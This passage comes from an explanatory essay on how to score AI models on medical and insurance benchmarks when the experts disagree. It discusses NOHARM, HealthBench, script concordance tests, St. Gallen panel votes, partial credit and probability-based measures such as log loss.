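Payout decisions allow a better comparison, and on these the experts scored 96.8% and the best model 80.2%. The conditions still differed, because the experts had the text of the rules throughout, while the models received the claim file without it when they judged the modules and the payout. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than the experts on single rules, so part of its shortfall on payouts may come from having to decide without the text of the rules.

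A correct payout decision also reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Models made the correct payout decision but misjudged at least one rule in 48% to 67% of claims, depending on the model. Even when a model got the original claim's amount right and judged every changed rule in the variant correctly, it still got the new amount wrong in 9% to 19% of such pairs. Professional disagreement can't explain these failures, because the answer follows from facts and formulas.

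All six models did worst on event and causation, where they were right on 70% to 76% of claims. The experts did best there, at 97.6%. Much of the difficulty in real files comes from causation, as with the damp in the outside wall, so the experts' high score suggests that the generator made causes unusually clear.

GPT-5.6 Sol generated the insurance claims and was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage. To check, the benchmark's makers had DeepSeek V4 Pro generate a second set of claims. No model's accuracy on payout decisions differed between the two sets by more than 1.1 percentage points for any type of insurance.

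### Rating actions and keeping an uncertain class

Experts who would write different treatment plans for a real case can often still agree about particular actions. Medical researchers have long used the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method to collect such judgements. Each expert rates an action from 1 to 9 based on whether its expected benefits to the patient outweigh its expected harms, ignoring cost. A rating of 1 to 3 means the action is inappropriate, 4 to 6 that its value is uncertain, and 7 to 9 that it is appropriate. In the standard form, the panel rates every action twice, with a discussion in between, and an action that still divides the panel also counts as uncertain.

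*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adapted the scale for NOHARM, a benchmark based on written requests from general physicians to specialists. Three physicians looked through a sample of 4,356 such consultations at Stanford and picked 149 that were detailed enough and clinically important. They altered the cases to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and 100 entered the benchmark, ten from each of ten specialties.

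Every specialist reviewing a case had to approve both the case and its recommended treatment, so one dissenter could exclude the case. In 61% of the cases, the specialists made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information, so the added details probably prevented some disagreement before the rating began.

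To find out what a model might recommend, the team asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions on each case. A physician, with help from language models, merged the resulting 17,278 actions into 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for 12,747 ratings in all.

The ratings also determine how serious a mistake is. Leaving out an appropriate action is an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one is an error of commission. A rating of 9 or 1 makes the error severe, 8 or 2 moderate, and 7 or 3 mild. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Otherwise it drops one level.

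Wu and colleagues illustrate the approach with a simple urinary tract infection. The ratings below are invented:

| Action | Three ratings | Class | When a response makes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a standard antibiotic | 9, 9, 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out (severe) |
| Order a urine test | 8, 8, 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out (moderate) |
| Explain when to come back | 7, 7, 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out (mild) |
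| Repeat the urine test after treatment | 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | Never |
| Prescribe an opioid painkiller | 2, 2, 2 | Inappropriate | Including it (moderate) |

The three raters' scores were within two points of each other, which Wu and colleagues call concordance, for 95.5% of actions. That figure covers only the appropriate and inappropriate actions, not the uncertain ones, on which raters are more likely to differ.

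The definition is also generous because any three ratings between 7 and 9 are within two points of each other. Raters who all consider an action appropriate therefore always count as concordant, even if one thinks omitting it would do mild harm and another thinks severe harm. Ratings of 6, 7 and 8 count as well, though the first rater called the action uncertain. In 84% of cases the ratings were identical or one rater differed by a single point, which is better evidence of close agreement.

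### From Safety, Completeness and Restraint to a single score

The first version of NOHARM gave each model three scores. Safety measured how well a response avoided harmful errors, with a moderate error counting as much as five mild ones and a severe error as much as 25. Completeness measured how much of the appropriate care the response included. Restraint measured how closely the response kept to appropriate actions.

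Completeness and restraint can conflict. A response that recommends everything will be complete but show little restraint, and one that recommends almost nothing will omit necessary treatment. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. Telling GPT-5 to recommend more raised its Safety score, but the same approach lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

A later version, which includes tests from May and June 2026, uses one main score built from two parts. Precision is the share of a response's recommendations that the panel rated appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the response included. Suppose a response to the example above recommends everything except explaining when to come back. Two of its four recommendations are appropriate, and it includes two of the three appropriate actions. Leaving aside the extra weight for serious errors, the scores are:

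precision = 2/4 = 0.50

recall = 2/3 = 0.67

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

Recommending the repeat urine test never counts as a harmful error, but it lowers precision because the panel did not rate the test appropriate. The uncertain class therefore isn't entirely neutral, since a physician who thinks the test worthwhile scores slightly lower for recommending it.

Across 20 language models and four AI search tools for clinicians, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Doing nothing would have led to a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

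Whether some of the omissions count as errors depends on how much a consultation ought to cover. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models and general physicians may not treat counselling and follow-up as part of the task, although the instructions asked for a comprehensive answer. The grading software was also strict and often counted an action as missing when a response only implied it. The severe errors are still hard to dismiss, because in each case three physicians had independently given the action the most extreme rating.

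The uncertain class is useful because it lets a difficult case stay in the benchmark without forcing the panel to call every action right or wrong. But the label can cover two different situations that only the individual ratings distinguish. Three ratings of 5 mean that each expert sees benefit and harm as balanced, while ratings of 2, 5 and 8 mean that the experts disagree. A model that strongly recommends the action is overconfident in the first situation and agrees with one of the three experts in the second.

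### Criteria that several physicians approved

OpenAI's HealthBench removes disagreement from the criteria instead of the cases. Its consensus set scores responses only on the 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on beforehand, which OpenAI labels "Validated by 2+ physicians". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company also released a hard set of 1,000 conversations on which most models still failed. OpenAI compared seven of its older models on all three versions. Four of them scored as follows, in percent:

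| Model | Whole benchmark | Hard set | Consensus set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

On the full benchmark, the best of the seven models scored 35 points higher than the worst. On the consensus set the gap was eight points, and the smaller GPT-5 model outscored the larger one. GPT-4o scored 0% on the hard set and nearly 89% on the consensus set, so a buyer who saw only the consensus score would have thought it almost as good as its successors.

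These sets differ in how general their criteria are, as well as in expert agreement. A criterion that suits many conversations is likely to cover something basic, such as sending an emergency patient to hospital, while one written for a single conversation may cover a particular test or dose. The consensus set may therefore be easier because its criteria are more general, and this effect can't be distinguished in the scores from the effect of removing contested criteria.

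Physicians may also apply an approved criterion differently. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases when they used these 34 criteria. For example, two doctors can agree that a response should ask for missing information but disagree about whether one question at the end is enough.

Rewriting the criteria in more factual language might reduce disagreement, but probably not by much. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria by wording. There was more disagreement over criteria that called for a value judgement than over factual ones, but the criteria's wording, their length and the length of the responses together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

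*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, shows how much an approved list of criteria can differ from what doctors actually write. Physicians prepared 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, and a second physician reviewed every case. Some criteria are specific to the case, and others come from a shared bank of 73 that covers matters such as safety and communication.

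The team then asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Each physician presumably wrote down what seemed most important, while the criteria covered everything a good answer might contain, so a low score may mean that an answer is brief rather than wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also filtered their cases, but by difficulty, removing those on which answers from three language models had scored above 50%. This keeps the test hard, but doctors can agree on a case that is hard for models or disagree on an easy one. Despite its name, the benchmark does not measure how many physicians would have given the same answer.

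### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and tests work that clinicians might hand to a chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the benchmark uses conversations written by doctors, scoring by physicians at several levels and targeted filtering of the data. The tasks cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. In about a third of the examples, doctors deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been.

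A benchmark can therefore have several levels of review and still include difficult cases. Reviewers can keep a contested case and decide how to score it, whereas a filter would remove it. As with other forms of adjudication, though, the finished rubric usually contains no record that anyone objected.

Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. The Decoder points out that OpenAI both built the benchmark and tested its own product on it. Like the 34% in the Chinese study, the doctors' score shows competent professionals falling well short of a standard that other professionals helped write. It does not mean that more than half of what the doctors wrote was wrong.

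Newer models score well above that. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent team's results for 22 models on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 56.5 in each of the six named specialties and reached 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. The ten models with the best overall results had a median score of 49.4 in psychiatry and 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology. The benchmark still separates current models, since these ten ranged from 21.0 to 62.5 in safety and ethics, the widest range among the six kinds of medical expertise that the team compared.

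Nie and colleagues tested eight models on eight benchmarks and dropped any benchmark on which the three best models all scored at least 85 out of 100, or on which the models' scores had a standard deviation of four points or less. They dropped the original HealthBench because its scores were too close together. The first rule would have excluded the consensus set even with much older models, since all seven models in OpenAI's comparison scored above 88% on it.

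### What is gained and what leaves the test

When a model gets an item wrong that experts agree on, its developer cannot reply that many good professionals would have done the same. Two laboratories can also compare their scores on the same test without first arguing about whose opinion counts. These advantages matter if the aim is to catch serious mistakes, such as missing an emergency or paying a claim after the policy has expired. A low score is a good reason not to use a model, but a high score is weaker evidence in its favor because the test leaves out the items on which experts disagreed.

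Keeping only the items experts agree on makes a benchmark less representative of the work. In the breast pathology study, two pathologists agreed on 89% of invasive cancers but only 43% of atypia. At those rates, if a benchmark maker started with 100 slides of each and kept only those on which two pathologists agreed, 89 cancer slides and 43 atypia slides would remain. Atypia would fall from half of the test to about a third, although it is the diagnosis for which a second opinion would help most.

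A filter can also let contested items through by chance. Suppose the makers of an insurance benchmark show each claim to two handlers and keep it if they agree. If the two are picked at random from the ten handlers, the kitchen floor claim has a 40% chance of getting in, because 18 of the 45 possible pairs agree about it. Three of those 18 pairs would pay in part, so if the claim gets in, there is a one-in-six chance that its answer key is the minority's answer. If three handlers must agree, the claim's chance of getting in falls to 21 in 120, or 17.5%. A bigger panel makes the filter stricter, but it also leaves fewer items.

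Some evidence suggests that models are weakest on the items experts disagree about. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most about responses that should ask the user for more information. Nie and colleagues found that, in HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models had their lowest pass rate on criteria about gathering and clarifying information. The link is only suggestive, because the two results come from different benchmarks and models may simply be bad at asking questions. If the link holds, removing contested items would raise the models' scores.

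An example shows how much a filtered score can miss. An insurer has 100 claims. All ten handlers agree on 60 of them and split six to three to one on the other 40. Two models each give the agreed answer on 57 of the 60 clear claims, so both score 95% on a benchmark that keeps only those. On the contested claims, the first model always gives the majority's answer and the second always gives the answer that only one handler in ten chose. If a randomly chosen handler reviewed each claim, the expected number of agreements would be:

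first model: 57 + 40 × 0.6 = 81

second model: 57 + 40 × 0.1 = 61

The insurer would notice the difference within a week, but the benchmark gives both models the same score. Its makers could warn buyers by publishing how many items they removed, what kinds of items they were, and how the experts had answered them.

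## Scoring a single answer against a divided panel

A benchmark that keeps contested items can score them with partial credit, where an answer earns more if more experts chose it. Medical educators have used partial credit for decades in script concordance tests, which compare a student's judgements with those of a panel of doctors. In 2025, researchers gave a large set of these tests to language models. A 2026 study used votes from a breast cancer conference and counted how often a model picked the panel's first or second choice.

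### How a script concordance test works

The name "script concordance test" comes from a theory of how doctors think. According to the theory, doctors organise what they know into "scripts", which link illnesses with their signs and treatments, and use these scripts to judge what each new finding means for the patient. The test checks whether a student's judgements match those of experienced doctors.

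Fournier, Demeester and Charlin describe the format in *Script Concordance Tests* (2008). Each case is a short scenario that even experts cannot settle from the facts given. Each question about it gives a hypothesis or option, a new fact, and a five-point scale for rating the fact's effect on that hypothesis or option. The medical example below follows one of theirs, and the insurance example is invented.

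| Part | Medicine | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis or option | You are considering a CT scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung | You are thinking of refusing a claim for gradual damage |
| New fact | The patient is elderly and has had mild kidney trouble, which the scan's dye could worsen | Fitted cupboards hid the damage |
| Answer | The scan becomes strongly contraindicated (−2) to strongly indicated (+2) | Refusal becomes much less justified (−2) to much more justified (+2) |

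An answer of 0 means that the new fact makes no difference, not "I don't know". It takes experience to say confidently that a finding is irrelevant.

The panel members take the test separately, under the same conditions as the students. Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 members for an important examination. Going above 20 adds little reliability, and panels of fewer than ten are noticeably less reliable. The test makers then give each answer a credit:

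credit = panel members who chose the answer / panel members who chose the modal answer

In the paper's example, 15 members answer −2, two answer −1 and one answers 0. The credits are 15/15 = 1 for −2, 2/15 = 0.13 for −1 and 1/15 = 0.07 for 0. Nobody chose +1 or +2, so those answers get no credit. A student's score is the average credit over all questions, multiplied by 100.

### The ten handlers under partial credit

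The formula works for any list of answers, including the three that the handlers gave on the kitchen floor claim:

| Answer | Handlers who gave it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Pay in part | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| "Repaint the car" | 0 | 0/6 = 0 |

A model that recommends part payment now does better than one that answers nonsense. The handlers themselves still fall short of full marks:

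average handler = (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10 = 0.77

Even that figure is a little high, because each handler's own vote helped set the credits. Scoring each handler against the other nine lowers the average to 0.70. The six who would pay in full still earn 1, the three who would pay in part earn 2/6, and the one who would refuse earns 0.

Real specialists score at about this level. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 76.7 for 47 radiation oncologists, 71.2 for 38 doctors training in the specialty and 51.6 for 70 medical students. A model that scored 75 on the same test would be performing like a specialist, although 75% on an ordinary examination might look mediocre.

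The baseline for random guessing is also higher than it looks. Someone who picks one of the handlers' three answers at random earns (1 + 0.5 + 0.17) / 3 = 0.56 on average. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the guesser averages 0.33 and the handlers average 0.6. Partial credit raises both averages, but it raises the guesser's more, so the gap narrows from 27 points to 21.

The formula gives an evenly divided panel the same average score as a unanimous one. If five handlers would pay in full and five in part, both answers earn full credit, so the average handler scores 1. A low panel average therefore indicates a clear favourite with some dissent rather than the greatest disagreement. Fournier and colleagues regard questions with very wide disagreement as noise and advise against using them, which brings back the filtering that partial credit was supposed to avoid.

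### Language models on 750 questions

McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 script concordance questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. The questions came from several countries and specialties. For comparison, they had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (qualified doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors).

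Their preprint of February 2025, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, of which GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%. The version published later that year in the journal NEJM AI covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published study, gives these scores:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 58.2 |
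| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1 |

The models did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical examinations. They matched or beat the students on several of the tests but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. If any of those attending physicians also sat on the panels, their own votes would have raised their scores a little, as happened with the handlers.

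The pattern of answers may be more informative than the total scores. The models chose the ends of the scale too often and changed their assessment of a hypothesis when the new fact should have made no difference. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. This tendency was strongest in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. PcMED Project suggests that such training may make models less flexible when a case is uncertain. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, outscored three reasoning models. But the top scorer, o3, is a reasoning model, so the training alone can't explain the low scores.

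These models are now old. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 750 questions on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as one of 19 medical benchmarks with answers that software can check. Its overall ranking uses win rates, where a model earns a point for each rival it beats on a benchmark and half a point for each tie. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, with a win rate of 66%. A win rate does not measure how close a model is to the experts, because the ranking would stay the same if every model gained ten points on the script concordance questions.

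### Objections to the scoring

Some medical education researchers, notably Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, doubt that script concordance scores measure clinical reasoning. Among other things, they object that the scoring favours people who avoid the ends of the scale.

For example, suppose 15 doctors answer two questions. The new fact mildly supports the hypothesis in the first question and mildly counts against it in the second.

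| Answer | Votes, question 1 | Credit | Votes, question 2 | Credit | Average for giving this answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 3 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

A student who answers 0 both times without reading the case averages 0.50. A student who correctly judges which way each fact points, but answers +2 and then −2, averages only 0.38 despite knowing more medicine.

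To reduce this problem, Fournier and colleagues advise test makers to spread the panel's answers over the whole scale and to include some questions with clear answers, on which most panel members choose −2 or +2. Suppose the test also has two questions on which 12 of the 15 doctors choose the correct extreme and the other three choose the point next to it. The student who always answers 0 earns nothing on these and averages 0.25 over all four questions, while the student who answers too strongly now averages 0.69. But this requires enough clear questions, which are hard to supply in a test designed around uncertain cases.

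This objection affects how to read the models' results, because a model that answers +2 where doctors would answer +1 loses credit even though its answer has the right sign. Rescoring the answers on a three-point scale, with −2 and −1 merged and +1 and +2 merged, would show how much this matters. In the first question above, 11 doctors would then share the positive answer, and an original answer of +2 would earn full credit instead of 0.38. If the models' scores rose much more than the doctors' did, the models' main fault would be overstatement. The other fault McCoy and colleagues found would remain, because a model that treats an irrelevant fact as relevant is wrong on either scale.

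Another objection is that the formula gives credit for matching experts who are mistaken. Suppose the handler who would refuse the floor claim misread the date on the plumber's report. A model that misreads the same date and answers "refuse" still earns 0.17. The problem is worse if most of the panel makes the same mistake, because the wrong answer then earns full credit and the answer of the one expert who got it right earns only a fraction.

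Supporters of the method can reply that a rare mistake earns little credit, and less as the panel grows. If one member of a 20-person panel misreads a date and 12 choose the modal answer, the mistaken answer scores 0.08. Supporters can also point to evidence that scores rise with experience. In radiation oncology, for example, specialists outscored trainees, and trainees outscored students. Fournier and colleagues cite research in which questions that divided the panel separated experienced from inexperienced people better than questions on which everyone agreed. If most minority answers were blunders, the questions that divided the panel should have separated the two groups less well.

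This is reasonable support for the total scores, but it doesn't show that any particular minority answer deserves its credit. A rising score can also mean that people have learned what the panel thinks. In *Pain Management in Older Adults* (Meurant, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), 13 geriatricians supplied the credits for a test on pain relief after surgery. Seventeen anaesthesiologists averaged 45.8 on the test. They then attended a 60-minute session led by a geriatrician and a pharmacist, and averaged 59.5 when they retook the test a month later.

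The anaesthesiologists may well have learned something useful, since few had any earlier training in prescribing painkillers for older people. They may also have remembered the questions or picked up the geriatricians' preferences, and the study had no control group, so it cannot separate these effects. Their low first score measures how far their answers were from those of a panel in another specialty. It does not mean that they were beginners, since all of them had prescribed painkillers for at least six years.

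Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that the best way of scoring these tests is "still debated". Collecting the panel members' reasons would help benchmark makers distinguish a considered view from noise, and would let them remove a vote that rests on a misread date.

### First and second choices at St. Gallen

At the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, specialists vote on treatment questions for which the evidence is thin or conflicting. The votes are useful for testing models because they show how the panel split as well as which answer won, and because the panel is much larger than most. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) used 81 multiple-choice questions from the March 2025 conference. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question.

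The team asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each question once, in August and September 2025. It told each model to give an answer with its evidence and confidence, and to use nothing published after February 2025. All four models could search the web, so the team checked their answers for leaks. No answer mentioned the 2025 conference, and the vote shares were not published until after the test. Some answers did cite guidelines newer than the cut-off.

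Oseledchyk and colleagues measured how often a model picked the panel's most popular answer (first-choice agreement) and how often it picked either of the two most popular answers (top-2 agreement). Top-2 agreement applies only to the 66 questions with at least three options. Across the four models, first-choice agreement ranged from 54% to 64%, and top-2 agreement from 77% to 89%.

The floor claim shows how these measures compare with partial credit:

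| Answer | First choice | Partial credit | Top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay in part | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Average handler | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Random guess among the three | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Top-2 agreement is easy to explain and does not penalise a model for giving an answer that a sizeable minority chose. But it treats the second choice as equal to the first, however few experts chose it. If nine handlers would pay in full and one in part, "pay in part" would count as a match.

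Matching either of the panel's top two choices is also much easier than matching its first. The published percentages imply that the conference questions included 15 with two options, 14 with three, 35 with four and 17 with five or more. On the 66 questions with at least three options, random guessing would match the first choice about 25% of the time and one of the top two about 50% of the time, so the looser measure adds about 25 points without any knowledge of cancer. The models' first-choice agreement on the same 66 questions was 57%. Much of the rise to between 77% and 89% therefore comes from the change of measure, not from models narrowly missing the panel's first choice.

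### Consensus strength

A 60% majority is more impressive when experts had five options than when they had two. To put all the questions on one scale, Oseledchyk and colleagues calculated a normalised consensus strength:

consensus strength = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*) × 100

Here *P* is the share of experts who chose the modal answer and *k* is the number of options. The result is 100 if the experts are unanimous and 0 if the modal answer got no more votes than it would if they were spread evenly. For the ten handlers, *P* is 0.6 and *k* is 3:

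(0.6 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) × 100 = 40

With only two options, the same 60% would give a consensus strength of 20. The measure therefore depends on the list of options as well as the experts' views. If someone added "refer to a supervisor" to the handlers' list and nobody chose it, consensus strength would rise from 40 to 47 without any handler changing their mind. The formula also uses only the largest share of the votes, so splits of 6–4–0, 6–3–1 and 6–2–2 all score 40. Yet a model that answers "pay in part" agrees with four handlers in the first case and two in the last.

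Consensus strength was the best predictor of whether a model agreed with the panel. The models picked the panel's most common answer less than half the time when consensus was weak and 75% to 100% of the time when the panel was nearly unanimous. Each extra point of consensus strength multiplied the odds of a match by 1.04. An increase from 40 to 80 therefore multiplies the odds by 1.04⁴⁰, or about 4.8, which would turn a 50% chance of a match into about 83%.

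The study concludes that current models mainly amplify the existing evidence, in that they agree with experts when the evidence is coherent and give scattered answers when it is not. That may be true, but individual experts would produce much the same pattern. A randomly chosen panel member has a 60% chance of matching the modal answer when 60% of the panel chose it, and a 95% chance when 95% did. So weaker agreement on contested questions is not evidence that a model reasons badly about them. Missing the modal answer on nearly unanimous questions is more worrying, because almost any panel member would have given it.

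### Agreement and chance

A match is also more impressive when a question has more options. The study compares the models' first-choice agreement with random guessing, which would succeed 1/*k* of the time on a question with *k* options. The figures below are percentages and combine all four models. The question counts are inferred from the published results.

| Options | Questions | Models' agreement | Chance | Difference in points |
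|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 14 | 66.1 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 35 | 60.7 | 25.0 | 35.7 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 42.6 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| All | 81 | 58.6 | 29.8 | 28.9 |

Raw agreement was almost as high on two-option questions as on three-option ones, but random guessing would have matched the panel on half of the two-option questions. The models scored 15 points above that, with an uncertainty range of −5 to 33, so they may have done no better than chance or much better. The study had only 15 two-option questions, which is too few to tell.

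In the results Oseledchyk and colleagues report, the models beat chance by the most on questions with four options, both in points and by ratio (2.4 to 1). The ratio was about 2.3 to 1 on questions with five or more options, yet they write that the most complex questions departed most clearly from chance. Either way, a raw agreement rate overstates a model's performance on questions with few options and understates it on questions with many.

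The results do not support a ranking of the four models, because each answered every question only once and a model can give a different answer if asked again. All four chose the same option on just 29 of the 81 questions. According to the study, all four have since been withdrawn or replaced by newer versions.

### Forty questions on which the models diverged

To find out why the models departed from the panel, Oseledchyk and colleagues reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two of the four models had picked the panel's first choice. Oseledchyk, a breast cancer specialist, read the models' reasons and references and sorted the questions into three groups:

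| Judgement | Questions | Share of all 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap or inferior reasoning | 18 | 22% |
| Defensible alternative | 14 | 17% |
| Insight consistent with the evidence | 8 | 10% |

Thirteen of the 18 knowledge gaps concerned drug treatment for tumours that grow in response to hormones. Nine of those were about CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow the division of cancer cells. In seven scenarios, none of the models mentioned NATALEE, a major trial of one of these drugs, although one model used its results correctly elsewhere. The models also treated an immunotherapy that works before surgery as if it would work after surgery, although trials of that use had found no benefit.

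In the defensible group, the models' reasoning was technically sound but prioritised different considerations from the panel's. In the third group, the models sometimes favoured gentler treatment, such as hormone therapy instead of chemotherapy before surgery for some slow-growing tumours. If the review is right, the models had an acceptable case on 22 of the 40 questions, but first-choice scoring counts any answer other than the panel's favourite as a miss.

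The review depends on the judgement of one person, who knew both how the panel had voted and what the models had answered. One of the eight "insights" shows how much room there was for interpretation. All four models judged whether a patient should have a CDK4/6 inhibitor from the stage of the cancer after initial treatment, whereas the trials had used the stage before that treatment. Oseledchyk counted this as an insight because it raised a reasonable argument for less treatment, but another reviewer could easily have counted it as an error.

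A smaller check in *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark about how urgently patients need care, suggests that a second reviewer might well have sorted some questions differently. One physician reviewed 20 of its most ambiguous cases and agreed with GPT-5.4's answer in ten, but with the panel's median answer in only six. The physician also rated the model's description of the uncertainty 4 or 5 out of 5 in every case, including the ten where they disagreed with its answer, so a reviewer can accept a model's account of a problem and still choose a different answer. Twenty cases are too few to show that the model was closer than the panel to good practice.

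The St. Gallen review also left out the 41 questions on which at least three models agreed with the panel, so nobody checked whether a model had picked the popular answer while citing the wrong trial. A better review would cover all 81 questions and use several specialists. They would see the panel's choice and the models' choices side by side, each with a short argument, without being told which was which.

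## Scoring a model's probabilities against the panel's split

Partial credit and top-2 agreement both score a single answer, so they can't distinguish a model that slightly prefers full payment from one that is almost certain of it. To measure that difference, a benchmark maker can ask the model for a probability for every possible answer and compare those probabilities with the panel's split.

### Log loss and distance

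Suppose two models assign probabilities to full payment, partial payment and refusal of the kitchen floor claim. Model A gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and model B gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Both give full payment the highest probability, so any method that scores only the most probable answer gives them the same score.

Log loss looks at the probability the model gave to the answer an expert actually chose. If that probability is *q*, the loss is −ln *q*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.05 costs 3.00, so lower scores are better. Averaging over the panel gives the expected log loss:

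expected log loss = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the panel that chose answer *k*, and *q*ₖ is the model's probability for it. For the ten handlers:

model A: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

model B: −(0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.05 + 0.1 ln 0.05) = 1.26

Model B has a lower log loss than model A on the six handlers who would pay in full, but a higher one on the other four. No model can score below 0.90 on this claim, because expected log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the panel's shares. On a unanimous claim the minimum is 0. A benchmark with many contested claims therefore raises every model's log loss. Subtracting the minimum corrects for this, leaving 0 for model A and 0.36 for model B on this claim.

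A simpler measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

distance = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

Model B's distance is (0.3 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.30, so 30% of its probability would have to move to other answers to match the panel. A few more sets of probabilities show how the two measures behave:

| Pay in full, in part, refuse | Expected log loss | Distance |
|---|---|---|
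| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (model A) | 0.90 | 0 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 (model B) | 1.26 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Infinite | 0.40 |

Model B does worse on both measures than a forecast that uses no knowledge of insurance and gives each answer a probability of one third. It is also no closer to the panel than a model that gives part payment the highest probability, so a benchmark still needs to report which answer each model rates most likely. The last row shows a weakness of log loss. If even one panel member gives an answer to which the model assigned zero probability, the model's score is infinite, however good its other forecasts are.

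A less obvious weakness of distance is that it works only when the model is scored against the whole split. If a benchmark has one expert per claim, the distance from that expert's answer is 1 − *q*. Averaging this over the ten handlers gives 0.54 for model A and 0.44 for model B, so the overconfident model B now scores better. Log loss doesn't have this problem, because averaging it over individual handlers gives the same 0.90 and 1.26 as before.

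### Three ways to get the probabilities

Researchers get a model's probabilities in three main ways:

- stated probabilities, where the model writes out the percentages it expects;
- token probabilities, which the model computes internally for each possible next piece of text, such as "yes" or "no";
- repeated sampling, where the researcher collects many answers to the same question and counts them.

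Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show how far a model's token probabilities can differ from the odds it expresses in writing. They told a model how often the coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were badly off from the odds it had been given. When the model wrote out the odds, or a sequence of 30 flips, it came much closer.

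The researchers then asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women would answer opinion surveys and rate books. GPT-4's average distance from the real answers was 0.23 when it stated probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.55 when the researchers used its token probabilities. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.36, so whether GPT-4 beat that baseline depended on how the researchers obtained its prediction.

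The methods differ because a stated percentage is a forecast about other people, while a token probability is the model's own tendency to begin its answer with a certain word. Training on human preferences tends to concentrate token probabilities on a few options. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also describes them as much more concentrated than people's real opinions, and uses stated percentages instead. Repeatedly sampling one-word answers roughly reproduces the token probabilities. But if the model reasons before answering, it may reach different answers on different runs, and the token probabilities at the end of any one run won't show that variation.

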